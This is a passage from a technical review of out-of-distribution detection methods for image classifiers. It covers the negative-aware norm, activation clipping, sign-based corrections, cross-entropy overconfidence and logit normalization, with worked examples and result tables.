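Park and colleagues designed the negative-aware norm (NAN) for cases like their ImageNet network with a projection head, where the L1 norm of the head's hidden layer reached an AUROC of only 58.0%. They trace the failure to units that switch off. To see why, write the hidden logit as the activation on positive-sign units, $A$, minus the activation on the rest, $D$:

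$$\tilde f_k = A - D, \qquad A = \sum_{i:\, b_{ki}=+1} z_i, \qquad D = \sum_{i:\, b_{ki}=-1} z_i.$$

Training raises the hidden logit of the correct class, so it pushes $A$ up and $D$ down. ReLU outputs can't be negative, so $D$ can't fall below zero. The L1 norm is $A + D$, which is about $A$ for an ID image with $D$ close to zero. For a given $A$, the norm is therefore about the same no matter how many units are inactive.

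NAN brings the silent units back in by dividing the L1 norm by the number of active units:

$$\text{NAN}(z) = \frac{\|z\|_1}{\|z\|_0}, \qquad \|z\|_0 = \text{number of units with } z_i > 0.$$

The NAN score is the mean activation of the units that are on. The vectors $(3, 2, 0, 0)$ and $(2, 1, 1.5, 0.5)$ from the earlier example both have an L1 norm of 5, but their NAN scores are $5/2 = 2.5$ and $5/4 = 1.25$. The hidden classifier also gave the first vector a higher logit, 5 compared with 1 for the second.

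The two scores can disagree because NAN counts active units regardless of their signs. Suppose the signs for the predicted class are $(1, 1, 1, -1)$. Then $(3, 2, 0, 0)$ and $(3, 1, 1, 0)$ both have a hidden logit of 5, but NAN gives them 2.5 and 1.67. The second vector scores a third lower because it activates one more unit, even though that unit supports the class. The hidden-classifier theorem doesn't imply this penalty. When $D$ is zero, the hidden logit equals $A$ and, like the norm, doesn't account for the silent units. Dividing by the count is a separate idea, and it helps only if familiar inputs activate fewer units than unfamiliar ones.

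### Do familiar inputs activate fewer units?

In the ResNet-18 that Park and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the number of active units fell during training and ended lower for ID images than for OOD images. They plotted the reciprocal of this count, which lay between about 0.004 and 0.0065, or roughly 250 to 150 active units out of 512.

This seems to conflict with Dietterich and Guyer, who found that images of known classes had more activations above 1 than images of new classes. But they counted only strong activations, so both results can hold if a familiar image activates fewer units but activates them more strongly.

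There is some similar evidence from other networks. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that InceptionV3, a convolutional network, had much denser activations on ImageNet-R images of king penguins than on ID data. This is a single class under a change of style, so it is weak evidence about new classes. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a transformer's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The autoencoders tended to use more features for atypical inputs, but the transformer's own units may behave differently.

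The word "sparse" can mislead here. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) measures the sparsity of a language model's last hidden state $h$ as $\|h\|_1/d$, the mean absolute activation over all $d$ units, so a short vector counts as sparse even if every unit is on. Unfamiliar inputs are sparser by this measure but less sparse in Park and colleagues' sense. If every unit is active, NAN reduces to the same formula and ranks inputs exactly as the L1 norm does. *Farther the Shift* also warns that changes in this statistic can be weak or noisy for single inputs and become stable only when averaged over a dataset, which is a problem for a detector that must judge one input at a time.

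### NAN is not a norm

Unlike a norm, NAN can jump when its vector changes only slightly. If the third unit in $(3, 2, 0, 0)$ turns on with an activation of 0.01, the score falls from 2.5 to $5.01/3 = 1.67$. In a wide layer with 150 active units, one more that barely turns on lowers NAN by only about 0.7%. The jumps still matter if many units are close to zero, because a small change in the image can then switch many of them on or off together.

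Like a norm, the NAN score doubles when the vector is doubled. It therefore keeps the L1 norm's full dependence on length and adds a second factor that depends only on which units are on.

### Detection results

The main test used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together embeddings of images from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes. Park and colleagues computed NAN in the hidden layer of the projection head. For scores that need logits, they used a linear classifier trained on the frozen backbone. The comparison also included KNN, the distance to the nearest training features, and SSD, a Mahalanobis distance to clusters in the training data that needs no labels. The averages below cover iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

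| Detector | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 | FPR95 on Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.88 | 50.06 | 50.02 |
| MaxLogit | 90.05 | 42.25 | 42.25 |
| Energy | 90.42 | 39.62 | 39.31 |
| KNN | 90.27 | 44.38 | 19.29 |
| SSD | 90.95 | 42.92 | 11.63 |
| ViM | 91.91 | 37.04 | 14.47 |
| NAN | 92.32 | 31.59 | 43.46 |

NAN had the best averages, though its AUROC was only 0.4 points above ViM's. On Textures, NAN did much worse than the three scores that measure distance from the training features, and about as badly as MaxLogit and energy. Park and colleagues expect this because they regard NAN as a kind of classifier confidence, and classifiers can be overconfident on images far from the training data.

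NAN needs neither class labels nor a classification layer, so it also works on self-supervised networks. On a ResNet-50 trained without labels, its average AUROC was 87.6%, compared with 84.1% for KNN and 77.2% for SSD. It was ahead on plants and scenes but behind both on Textures. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, KNN was slightly better than NAN, with 95.5% against 95.0% when the network was trained with labels and 93.3% against 92.5% when it wasn't. NAN's 92.5% also required extra computation, since Park and colleagues averaged the score over nine shifted copies of each test image.

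In one-class detection, the training data come from a single class and everything else is OOD. A network that gave every image the same label had learned no useful norm, so Park and colleagues use self-supervised training, which treats each image as its own class. With each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the ID data, average AUROC was 93.7% for NAN, 92.1% for KNN and 91.1% for SSD. On the broader groupings of CIFAR-100 classes, it was 88.2%, 87.1% and 85.7%. CSI, a specialised method that trains the network to predict image rotations, reached 94.3% on CIFAR-10.

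Since NAN and the distance scores fail on different images, combining them should help. Park and colleagues divide the distance by NAN, so that an input looks most unfamiliar when it is far from the training data and its active units are weak. They also combine NAN with ReAct's clipping. On the ImageNet network the combinations gave:

| Score | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| NAN | 92.32 | 31.59 |
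| NAN with KNN | 92.99 | 29.26 |
| NAN with SSD | 93.42 | 27.51 |
| NAN with ReAct | 93.91 | 29.23 |
| NAN with ReAct and SSD | 94.61 | 24.57 |

Combining NAN with the KNN score also helped on a CIFAR-10 network trained with CIDER, a method that suits KNN especially well. NAN alone did much worse than KNN on images of house numbers, with an FPR95 of 73.8% against 4.4%, but it did better on scenes. Dividing the KNN distance by NAN lowered the average FPR95 from 18.5% to 11.7%.

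### The gain depends on the layer

Park and colleagues also removed the active count from NAN, which leaves the L1 norm. They did this at the average-pooling layer, which gives the last features of an ordinary ResNet, and at the hidden layer of the projection head.

| ID data and network | Layer | AUROC, L1 norm | AUROC, NAN | FPR95, L1 norm | FPR95, NAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Average pooling | 93.27 | 93.56 | 40.42 | 38.86 |
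| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with head | Projection head | 92.43 | 94.94 | 43.02 | 30.08 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Average pooling | 87.09 | 86.33 | 44.67 | 46.56 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 with head | Projection head | 57.99 | 92.32 | 95.22 | 31.59 |

Including the count raises AUROC by 34 points in the ImageNet projection head and lowers it by 0.8 at average pooling. The L1 norm alone works reasonably well at average pooling but is nearly useless in the head. The two ImageNet rows probably differ in training as well as layer, because Park and colleagues took their ordinary ResNet-50 from the PyTorch library, where training uses the cross-entropy loss. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the change comes from each.

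They suggest that pooling mixes the units of the feature map, so the network can't easily learn to switch units off. This is plausible because a pooled unit is zero only if it is off at every position in the feature map, and the last feature map of a ResNet-50 has 49 positions for a standard ImageNet photograph. If a unit were off at each position with a probability of 90%, independently, its average would be zero for only about 0.6% of images. The true share is higher because neighbouring positions are not independent, but a unit that responds to only one corner of the image still counts as fully active. The count of active units is therefore a poor measure of which patterns the network has left out.

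At average pooling, ID images may even have more evenly spread activation than OOD images, the opposite of the pattern NAN favours. SCALE, another detector, multiplies the feature vector by $e^r$ before computing the energy score, where $r$ is the total activation divided by the activation of the largest units. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) shows that ID images have a larger $r$ than OOD images on a ResNet-50's pooled features, so their activation is spread more evenly. If only the largest unit counts as "large", $(3, 2, 0, 0)$ has $r = 5/3 \approx 1.67$ and $(2, 1, 1.5, 0.5)$ has $r = 5/2 = 2.5$. SCALE thus favours the second vector and NAN the first. The two detectors measure slightly different things, but this disagreement is consistent with the small loss that the count causes at average pooling.

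### How much of NAN is still magnitude?

The projection-head result raises a doubt about what NAN measures. Park and colleagues tested the reciprocal of the active count alone as a score. Over the same four OOD sets, it averages 91.5% AUROC and 33.1% FPR95, compared with 92.3% and 31.6% for NAN. The number of silent units therefore accounts for nearly all of NAN's success on this network, and the feature magnitude in its numerator adds less than a point of AUROC.

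Magnitude contributed more on harder images. With ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O and a dataset of unfamiliar species added, the average AUROC was 87.4% for NAN and 84.4% for the count alone. Most of that gap came from ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers, where NAN reached 69.7% and the count 56.8%. NAN still accepted 88% of the ImageNet-O images as in-distribution at the usual threshold.

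On CIFAR-10, where the L1 norm alone already reached 92.4%, Park and colleagues conclude that both parts of NAN are needed. On ImageNet, they acknowledge that silent units account for most of the separation. This weakens the description of NAN as a corrected feature norm, at least for the network that produced its best-known result.

Feature magnitude was still useful elsewhere in the same network. The L2 norm of the 128-dimensional embedding that follows the hidden layer had an AUROC of 84.1%, against 58.0% for the L1 norm of the hidden layer itself. A claim that "the feature norm" detects OOD inputs therefore means little unless it specifies the layer.

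The width of the layer also affects the count. Park and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models whose last hidden layer had between 8 and 4,096 units. NAN tended to improve as the layer grew, especially in FPR95, and it was less sensitive to width than the L1 norm. They argue that a wider layer better captures the tendency of units to switch off.

### Units that are never exactly zero

The active count is easy to define for ReLU, which outputs exact zeros, but other activation functions rarely do. GELU, which many transformers use, turns a moderately negative input into a small negative output, no lower than about −0.17. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant. If NAN counted every non-zero unit with these functions, almost all units would count as active and the denominator would hardly vary.

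Park and colleagues avoid this by counting a unit as off when its activation is zero or less. For a GELU-like vector $(3, 2, -0.1, -0.1)$, dividing by the number of non-zero units gives $5.2/4 = 1.3$, while their rule gives $5.2/2 = 2.6$. On CIFAR-10 with the projection head, dividing by this count cut FPR95 from 43.0% to 30.1% with ReLU, from 44.7% to 30.6% with Leaky ReLU and from 43.8% to 35.0% with GELU. The smaller gain with GELU suggests that the sign of a near-zero output is a less reliable indicator of whether a GELU unit is off.

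The rule breaks down when negative values are as large as positive ones, because a negative activation no longer means that a unit is off. The vector $(3, 1, 1, -1)$ has an L1 norm of 6 and three positive units, so its NAN score is $6/3 = 2$. Reversing every sign gives $(-3, -1, -1, 1)$, which has the same L1 norm but only one positive unit, so its score is 6. Without biases, this also reverses the sign of every logit. The score triples even though every activation keeps its magnitude, so it isn't measuring how strongly the layer responds.

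The features of ViT-B/16 are signed in this way and nearly constant in norm, so Park and colleagues did not apply NAN to them directly. They froze the network, added a projection head with one hidden ReLU layer, and trained the head on ImageNet for ten epochs.

| Detector, ViT-B/16 | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the head's hidden layer | 63.78 | 79.50 |
| Energy | 66.87 | 67.09 |
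| Mahalanobis distance | 78.42 | 71.86 |
| MSP | 83.26 | 66.87 |
| KNN | 85.90 | 63.75 |
| NAN | 85.57 | 60.22 |

NAN matched KNN, and the active count again accounted for most of the result. But the added head requires ID training data, a choice of architecture and a new training run, whereas NAN alone has no settings to tune and stores no training features.

Park and colleagues give two limitations of NAN. As a classifier output, it may share the weaknesses of other classifier-based detectors, and it needs a projection head. An ordinary classifier has no such head, and at its pooled features NAN offers little or no improvement over the L1 norm.

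### Corrections that use the signs of the class weights

NAN treats every active unit alike. Later detectors compare each activation with its classifier weight, which restores the distinction between supporting and opposing units that NAN dropped.

Kim and colleagues split the largest logit in the same way as the hidden logit, but with the real weights. $C_p$ is the sum of the terms $w_i z_i$ that raise the predicted class's logit, and $C_n$ is the total size of the terms that lower it. Without a bias, the logit is $C_p - C_n$. Their measure, which they call anti-coherence, is the opposing share:

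$$\text{Anti-coherence} = \frac{C_n}{C_p + C_n}.$$

With weights $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, the vector $(3, 2, 0, 0)$ has an anti-coherence of 0 and $(2, 1, 1.5, 0.5)$ has 0.4. A barely active opposing unit has little effect on anti-coherence, since $(3, 2, 0.01, 0)$ scores 0.002, whereas the same unit cut NAN by a third. Anti-coherence doesn't depend on the vector's length, because scaling $z$ scales both sums equally. It tended to be higher for OOD images than for ID images across the backbones that Kim and colleagues plotted.

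They use it to correct SCALE, which fails on signed features for much the same reason as NAN would. Its ratio sums activations, and positive and negative values cancel. On Swin-B, *DAVIS* reports an average AUROC of 28.5% for SCALE, far worse than guessing. Kim and colleagues first compare two repairs, setting negative activations to zero or taking absolute values, and then subtract a multiple of the anti-coherence from $r$. These are average AUROCs over five OOD sets, with ImageNet as the ID data:

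| Network | Energy | SCALE | Negatives set to zero | Absolute values | Absolute values and anti-coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.71 | 90.24 | 90.24 | 90.24 | 90.65 |
| Swin-B | 64.20 | 63.58 | 76.06 | 77.51 | 83.29 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.05 | 68.31 | 78.73 | 81.59 | 82.92 |
| BEiTv2-B | 78.72 | 66.84 | 75.38 | 81.17 | 86.00 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 66.60 | 50.79 | 67.30 | 80.89 | 82.52 |

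The ResNet-50 has no negative features, so both repairs leave SCALE unchanged. On all seven networks with negative features, including the four in the table, replacing those features with their absolute values worked better than setting them to zero, by between 0.3 and 13.6 points. Negative activations in these networks therefore contain information about familiarity, and a detector that treats them as inactive, as NAN's count does, probably discards some of it. Kim and colleagues did not test NAN itself. Their method did worse than several simpler detectors on CIFAR-100, which they suspect is because the dataset has few training images per class.

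The signs can also be applied to an input's deviation from its class. Ling, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *CADRef*, start with the distance between $z$ and the mean training feature $\mu$ of the predicted class, relative to the length of $z$:

$$E = \frac{\|z - \mu\|_1}{\|z\|_1}.$$

Longer vectors are treated as more familiar. A vector pointing along the class mean has an error of 1 if it is half as long as the mean but only 0.5 if it is twice as long. Ling and colleagues then separate the deviations that raise the predicted class's logit from those that lower it. Suppose the class mean is $(3, 2, 0, 0)$ and the signs are $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. The input $(2, 1, 1.5, 0.5)$ deviates by $(-1, -1, 1.5, 0.5)$, and every entry lowers the logit. The input $(4, 3, 0, 0)$ deviates by $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, and both nonzero entries raise it.

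On a DenseNet-201 with scene images from SUN as OOD data, the opposing deviations alone had an AUROC of 86.1%, compared with 71.5% for the supporting deviations and 84.2% for the whole error. Supporting deviations are ambiguous because an unusually clear photograph of a dog and an unfamiliar object with dog-like features can both exceed the class average. Ling and colleagues found that this overlap between ID and OOD images occurs mainly at high energy scores. Dividing the supporting part by the input's energy score raised its AUROC to 89.1%, and adding the opposing part raised it only to 89.2%.

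The gain is smaller when averaged over seven ImageNet architectures. The undivided error had an average AUROC of 87.7% and the full method 88.2%, while FPR95 fell from 52.6% to 50.3%. On the ResNet-50, AUROC fell by 0.7 points. The best earlier detector averaged 84.9% AUROC, so most of the advantage over earlier detectors comes from comparing features with the class mean, not from the signs.

Zou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GAFD-CC*, object that this split relies on the predicted class, which may be wrong for an OOD input. They instead split the units by the sign of each unit's weights summed over all classes. But under plain gradient descent the cross-entropy loss leaves this sum unchanged, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero. Its sign may therefore reflect little more than the network's random initial weights.

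Their ablation on ViT-B/16 fits this concern. The split alone left the average AUROC at 86.9% and slightly worsened the FPR95, from 60.5% to 60.7%. Results improved only when they also divided the two parts by different averages of the energy score, and the gain was small, with AUROC rising to 87.1%. Compared with Ling and colleagues' method, the complete detector's AUROC was 0.7 points higher on ResNet-50, less than 0.2 points higher on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, and one point lower on DenseNet-201.

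## When does a large magnitude give false confidence?

Like the ordinary norm, the negative-aware norm assumes that stronger activation means a more familiar input. This assumption can fail because the cross-entropy loss keeps pushing logits up after the network has learned which class is correct, and because some unfamiliar inputs activate the last layer strongly.

### Why the cross-entropy loss favours large logits

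Multiply all the logits of one training example by a number $s$. If the true class is $y$, the loss becomes

$$L(s) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-s(f_y - f_j)}\Big).$$

If $y$ already has the largest logit, every exponent is negative, so a larger $s$ shrinks every term and lowers the loss. If another class leads, its term grows and the loss rises. The predicted class is the same for every positive $s$. For example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0:

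| Scale $s$ | Logits | Top probability | Loss if class 1 is correct | Loss if class 2 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 10, 5, 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.01 |

Mistakes therefore limit the scale. If three examples have these logits and class 1 is correct for two of them, the total loss is lowest at $s \approx 1.24$, where the top probability is 0.73, close to the true success rate of two in three. But a large network can often classify every training image correctly. The loss then keeps falling as $s$ grows, and only weight decay or the end of training limits $s$. The network then gives similarly high probabilities to new images, some of which it gets wrong.

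Wei and colleagues found that the average logit norm of a WRN-40-2 trained on CIFAR-10 rose during training, both for CIFAR-10 images and for SVHN house numbers, which were not in the training data. They conclude that the growing norm causes overconfidence and makes the two datasets hard to separate. Their example of an OOD image with a softmax confidence of 1.0 supports the claim about overconfidence. The claim about separation doesn't follow from the plot, because two averages can rise together while the images keep the same order. The MSP of the ordinary network still separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 93.5%, although its FPR95 was a poor 50.3%.

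### Growth shared by all inputs and growth that differs between them

If training doubles all the class weights and biases, the logits of every image double, whether the image is in-distribution or not. MaxLogit doubles too, so its AUROC and FPR95 don't change. The MSP moves towards 1 for nearly all images. Its ranking of images can change a little, because doubling the logits has the same effect as halving the temperature.

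Growth that differs between inputs is more serious. The table below uses the familiar input and input A from the three-class example, whose features point in the same direction but have lengths of 10 and 3. Only the feature lengths change, while the class weights stay fixed.

| Case | Lengths (familiar, A) | MaxLogit (familiar, A) | MSP (familiar, A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 2.5, 0.75 | 4, 1.2 | 0.968, 0.696 |
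| Both four times longer | 10, 3 | 16, 4.8 | 1.000, 0.983 |
| Both 16 times longer | 40, 12 | 64, 19.2 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| Only A grows further | 10, 12 | 16, 19.2 | 1.000, 1.000 |

Input A has the same feature vector in the last two rows. In the third row, MaxLogit ranks A below the familiar input, whose vector is more than three times as long. In the fourth row, MaxLogit ranks A above the familiar input. Feature length means little on its own, so a detector has to compare it with the feature lengths of ID images from the same network.

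A large magnitude can cause overconfidence and still help detect unfamiliar inputs, because overconfidence depends on the size of the probabilities and detection depends on their order. Both effects appear in the second row of the table, where A gets a probability of 0.983 but still ranks below the familiar input. A fixed threshold of 0.9 would reject A early in training and accept it later. Resetting the threshold using ID images would avoid this problem until the probabilities became too close to 1 to tell apart.

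With weight decay, Park and colleagues found the reverse of shared growth, since all the feature vectors became shorter while the ID and OOD norms stayed apart. Wei and colleagues also used weight decay, but their rising curves don't contradict this result, because logits can grow through the class weights while feature vectors shrink.

### Scaling an input without limit

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU network assign a probability close to 1 to some class.

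The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, and max or average pooling. These networks are piecewise affine, which means that they divide the input space into finitely many regions and compute

$$f(x) = V^l x + a^l$$

in region $l$, with a matrix $V^l$ and a vector $a^l$ that are constant within the region. The theorem also requires that no $V^l$ has two identical rows, so no two classes respond in exactly the same way to changes in the input. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Then for almost any input $x$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a scale $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ whose softmax probability at $\alpha x$ is at least $1 - \epsilon$. The exceptions have zero volume.

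The proof follows the ray $\beta x$ outwards from the origin as $\beta$ grows. Inputs that switch on the same units lie in the same region, and each region is convex, so a ray that leaves a region can't re-enter it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one for good. In that last region, the lead of class $k$ over class $j$ is

$$f_k(\beta x) - f_j(\beta x) = \beta \, (v_k - v_j) \cdot x + (a_k - a_j),$$

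where $v_k$ is row $k$ of the region's matrix. The rows differ, so $(v_k - v_j) \cdot x$ is zero only if $x$ lies on a particular hyperplane. For every other $x$, one class has a steeper slope than all the rest. Its lead grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

Suppose the three logits in the last region are $0.3\beta - 1$, $0.2\beta + 2$ and $0.1\beta$. At $\beta = 10$ they are 2, 4 and 1, and class 2 has the highest probability, 0.84. At $\beta = 30$ the first two logits tie at 8. At $\beta = 100$ the logits are 29, 22 and 10, and class 1 has a probability of 0.999. Confidence falls before it rises, as in the earlier example with biases, but the constants matter less as $\beta$ increases.

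The feature vector must also grow without limit, because the gap between two class logits is at most $\|z\|$ times the length of the difference between their weight vectors, plus a constant from the biases. A detector based on the feature norm would therefore score these inputs as strongly in-distribution. NAN fails in the same way, since the set of active units is fixed in the last region while their activations keep growing. If the class weights are centred, MaxLogit and energy rise too. Raising the softmax temperature only delays the failure, because scaling the input far enough overcomes any fixed temperature.

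Hein and colleagues contrast this with a radial basis function network, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl} \, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}.$$

Far from every training example all the bumps are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the probabilities nearly uniform. To see how far is far enough, add up the absolute differences between the coefficients of two classes, and let $A$ be the largest such sum over all pairs of classes. Every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if the squared distance to the nearest training example is at least

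$$\frac{1}{\gamma} \log \frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}.$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 10$, any input farther than about 2.2 from every training example gets class probabilities between 9% and 11%.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values have an upper limit and a photograph multiplied by 100 is no longer a photograph. It also doesn't cover transformers, whose attention and layer normalisation are not piecewise affine. Kang and colleagues found that predictions drift towards a constant guess under rotation, noise and changes of style. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because those shifts change what an image contains, while the theorem concerns multiplying the same image by an ever larger number.

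Hein and colleagues tried to prevent overconfidence on images with valid pixel values by training networks to give uniform predictions on noise images. These images filled half of each training batch and were made by shuffling pixels or drawing them at random, then blurring the result. Networks trained this way could still be very confident on slightly altered noise, so the researchers searched near each noise image for the image on which the network was most confident, and trained on that image instead.

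### A few very strong units

High confidence on OOD images can also come from a few units. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) compared the average activation of each unit in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images and on iNaturalist plant photographs. The averages were nearly the same across units for ImageNet but varied much more for iNaturalist, where a few units had very high averages.

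Suppose a class has a weight of 1 on each of four units. A familiar image has activations $(1.2, 0.9, 1.0, 0.8)$ and an unfamiliar one has $(0.2, 0.1, 6, 0.3)$. Their logits are 3.9 and 6.6, and their L2 norms are 2.0 and 6.0, so both scores are higher for the unfamiliar image because of its third unit. Sun and colleagues clip every activation at a threshold $c$, replacing $z_i$ with $\min(z_i, c)$. With $c = 1$, the logits become 3.7 and 1.6, so the familiar image now has the higher logit.

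They set $c$ to a percentile of the activations on ID data, using images of Gaussian noise to choose the percentile. These are the results of the energy score on the ResNet-50, averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places365 and Textures:

| Clipping percentile | Threshold $c$ | AUROC | FPR95 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 86.2 | 58.4 | 75.1 |
| 99th | 2.25 | 90.5 | 44.6 | 75.1 |
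| 95th | 1.50 | 92.4 | 35.4 | 74.8 |
| 90th | 1.00 | 93.0 | 31.4 | 73.8 |
| 80th | 0.72 | 89.5 | 41.5 | 71.9 |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 67.1 |

Clipping the top 1% of activations lowers the FPR95 by 14 points, so a good part of the false confidence comes from rare, extreme values. Clipping at the 65th percentile makes detection much worse than not clipping, so the size of ordinary activations is useful evidence and only the largest are misleading. Clipping also lowers classification accuracy, but a system can avoid this by using the clipped activations for detection and the original ones for classification.

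The gain was largest on ImageNet. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the energy score rose only from 93.6% to 94.3%. The gain on the ImageNet network also varied by test set, with FPR95 falling by 35 points on iNaturalist but by only six on Textures.

*DAVIS* found that activations in most feature channels are higher for ID inputs, which seems to contradict Sun and colleagues. Both can be right, because an OOD input may activate most units weakly and a few very strongly. The L2 norm will then give more false confidence than the L1 norm, since squaring gives more weight to large activations. But clipping doesn't always make a norm more useful. In the ResNet-50 with a projection head that Park and colleagues tested, clipping lowered the L1 norm's average AUROC over seven OOD sets from 60.4% to 51.6%, while NAN's rose slightly from 87.4% to 88.7%.

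### Photographs with long feature vectors

*Mahalanobis++* reports a more ordinary case of false confidence. It plots the feature norms of ImageNet images, NINCO's hand-picked photographs of other classes, and simple synthetic images such as noise, for a range of public ImageNet models. NINCO images tended to have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, and noise images mostly had shorter ones, whether or not the models were pretrained on larger datasets. The paper bases its claim that real networks violate the assumption behind NAN on these plots.

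The plots are a serious objection to using the feature norm of an off-the-shelf model, but they don't test NAN directly, because they show the norm of the features that feed the classifier and NAN works best in a projection head. Results also depend on the OOD images. The L1 norm of an ordinary ResNet-50 worked reasonably well for Park and colleagues, but they tested it on plants, scenes and textures, which are easier to tell from ImageNet than the near-OOD images of NINCO.

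*Mahalanobis++* also criticises Park and colleagues for relying mostly on evidence from simple networks trained for a very long time. This is fair for the experiments behind the hidden-classifier theorem, but Park and colleagues also tested NAN on a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16.

The pattern is not uniform even within *Mahalanobis++*. On a SwinV2-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, a large share of the NINCO images had fairly short vectors, which is why the Mahalanobis distance missed so many of them. In the paper's rescaling test, halving the OOD vectors made the Mahalanobis distance accept all of them, while doubling them eliminated false positives.

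The feature norm of the SwinV2-B also varied a lot between ImageNet classes. A detector that used one norm threshold for all classes would probably reject many familiar images from classes with short vectors and accept unfamiliar images that resemble a class with long vectors. These differences between classes are not shared growth, and they don't indicate how familiar an image is.

The training recipe strongly affects how much feature norms vary. Among the vision transformers in *Mahalanobis++*, one trained with a carefully tuned mix of augmentation and regularisation (augreg) had nearly constant feature norms, both within and across classes. Another was fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with a different learning rate and augmentation, and its norms varied strongly. This second model was also slightly more accurate, so you can't tell from a model's accuracy whether its feature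 norm is reliable.

### Newer networks, transformers and vision-language models

*Mahalanobis++* also compares logit scores on 44 ImageNet models, which helps test how well the older results carry over. The table gives the FPR95 for some of these models, averaged over five OOD sets. DeiT3 is a vision transformer. CLIP and SigLIP are vision-language models trained to match images with captions. Their image networks were later adapted to classify ImageNet.

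| Model | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | Energy with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 75.8 | 95.9 | 99.4 |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive loss | 54.0 | 48.4 | 47.3 | 42.1 |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 59.7 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| DeiT3-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 55.9 | 52.0 | 54.7 | 45.9 |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 43.4 | 35.3 | 35.5 | 30.9 |
| ViT-L/14 from CLIP | 31.5 | 26.5 | 25.2 | 24.6 |
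| ViT from SigLIP | 45.5 | 41.8 | 47.1 | 39.4 |
| Average of all 44 models | 52.7 | 49.0 | 53.0 | 51.0 |

Energy did worse than the MSP on 18 of the 44 models, most of which had not been pretrained on a larger dataset. On the ordinary ResNet-50 it accepted 95.9% of OOD images, slightly more than the 95% that a random score would accept. This network classifies 80.9% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.1% for the one that Sun and colleagues used, which suggests that it was trained with a newer recipe.

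Large magnitude probably did not cause that failure. With 1,000 classes, energy exceeds MaxLogit by at most 6.9, so the two scores can disagree this much only if many images have largest logits within 6.9 of each other. This ResNet-50's logits are therefore likely to be small, and energy depends heavily on how many classes have similar logits.

Clipping helped on 32 of the 44 models but lowered the average FPR95 by only two points, far less than the 27 points in the original ReAct experiment. Clipping made the ordinary ResNet-50 and DeiT3-B/16 worse. Krumpl and colleagues argue that researchers have implicitly tuned many detectors to the activations of convolutional networks. Their tests on four ViT-B/16 models support this.

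Transformers may not show the same pattern of a few very strong units. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to the summary vector that a vision transformer passes to its classifier. On OOD images, the features that normally dominate for the predicted class were weaker, and the activation was spread over other features. Clipping the largest values would do little to correct this. However, the autoencoder's features are not the transformer's own units, so the original vector could still contain a few extreme activations.

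In vision-language models, the risk of false confidence from a large feature magnitude depends on how the model classifies. CLIP usually compares images with captions in a way that ignores magnitude, but magnitude affects the logits if the image network feeds an ordinary linear classifier instead. *Mahalanobis++* found a strong correlation between feature magnitude and Mahalanobis distance in a CLIP network with such a classifier. Scaling the features to unit length lowered the distance's FPR95 from 43.2% to 28.1% on CLIP's ViT-B/16.

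## What does logit normalization change, and what did it achieve?

Ordinary cross-entropy training keeps lengthening the logit vectors of images that the network already classifies correctly, because longer vectors lower the loss. Wei and colleagues proposed logit normalization (LogitNorm) to remove this incentive. They divide the logits by their own length and by a temperature $\tau$ before computing the cross-entropy for the true class $y$:

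$$L = -\log \frac{e^{f_y/(\tau \|f\|)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k/(\tau \|f\|)}}.$$

They do this only in training. At test time the network uses the raw logits, so their length can still affect every detection score.

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) included logit normalization among nine losses they compared on ImageNet, where it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.0% to 77.8%. They were interested in accuracy and in reusing the features for other tasks. Wei and colleagues later applied the loss to OOD detection.

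### Why the length of the logits drops out

Multiplying all the logits by a positive number leaves $f/\|f\|$ unchanged, so the LogitNorm loss stays the same. In the earlier example with class 1 correct, scaling the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (10, 5, 0) cut the ordinary loss from 0.41 to 0.007. With LogitNorm and $\tau = 1$, the loss is 0.72 at every scale.

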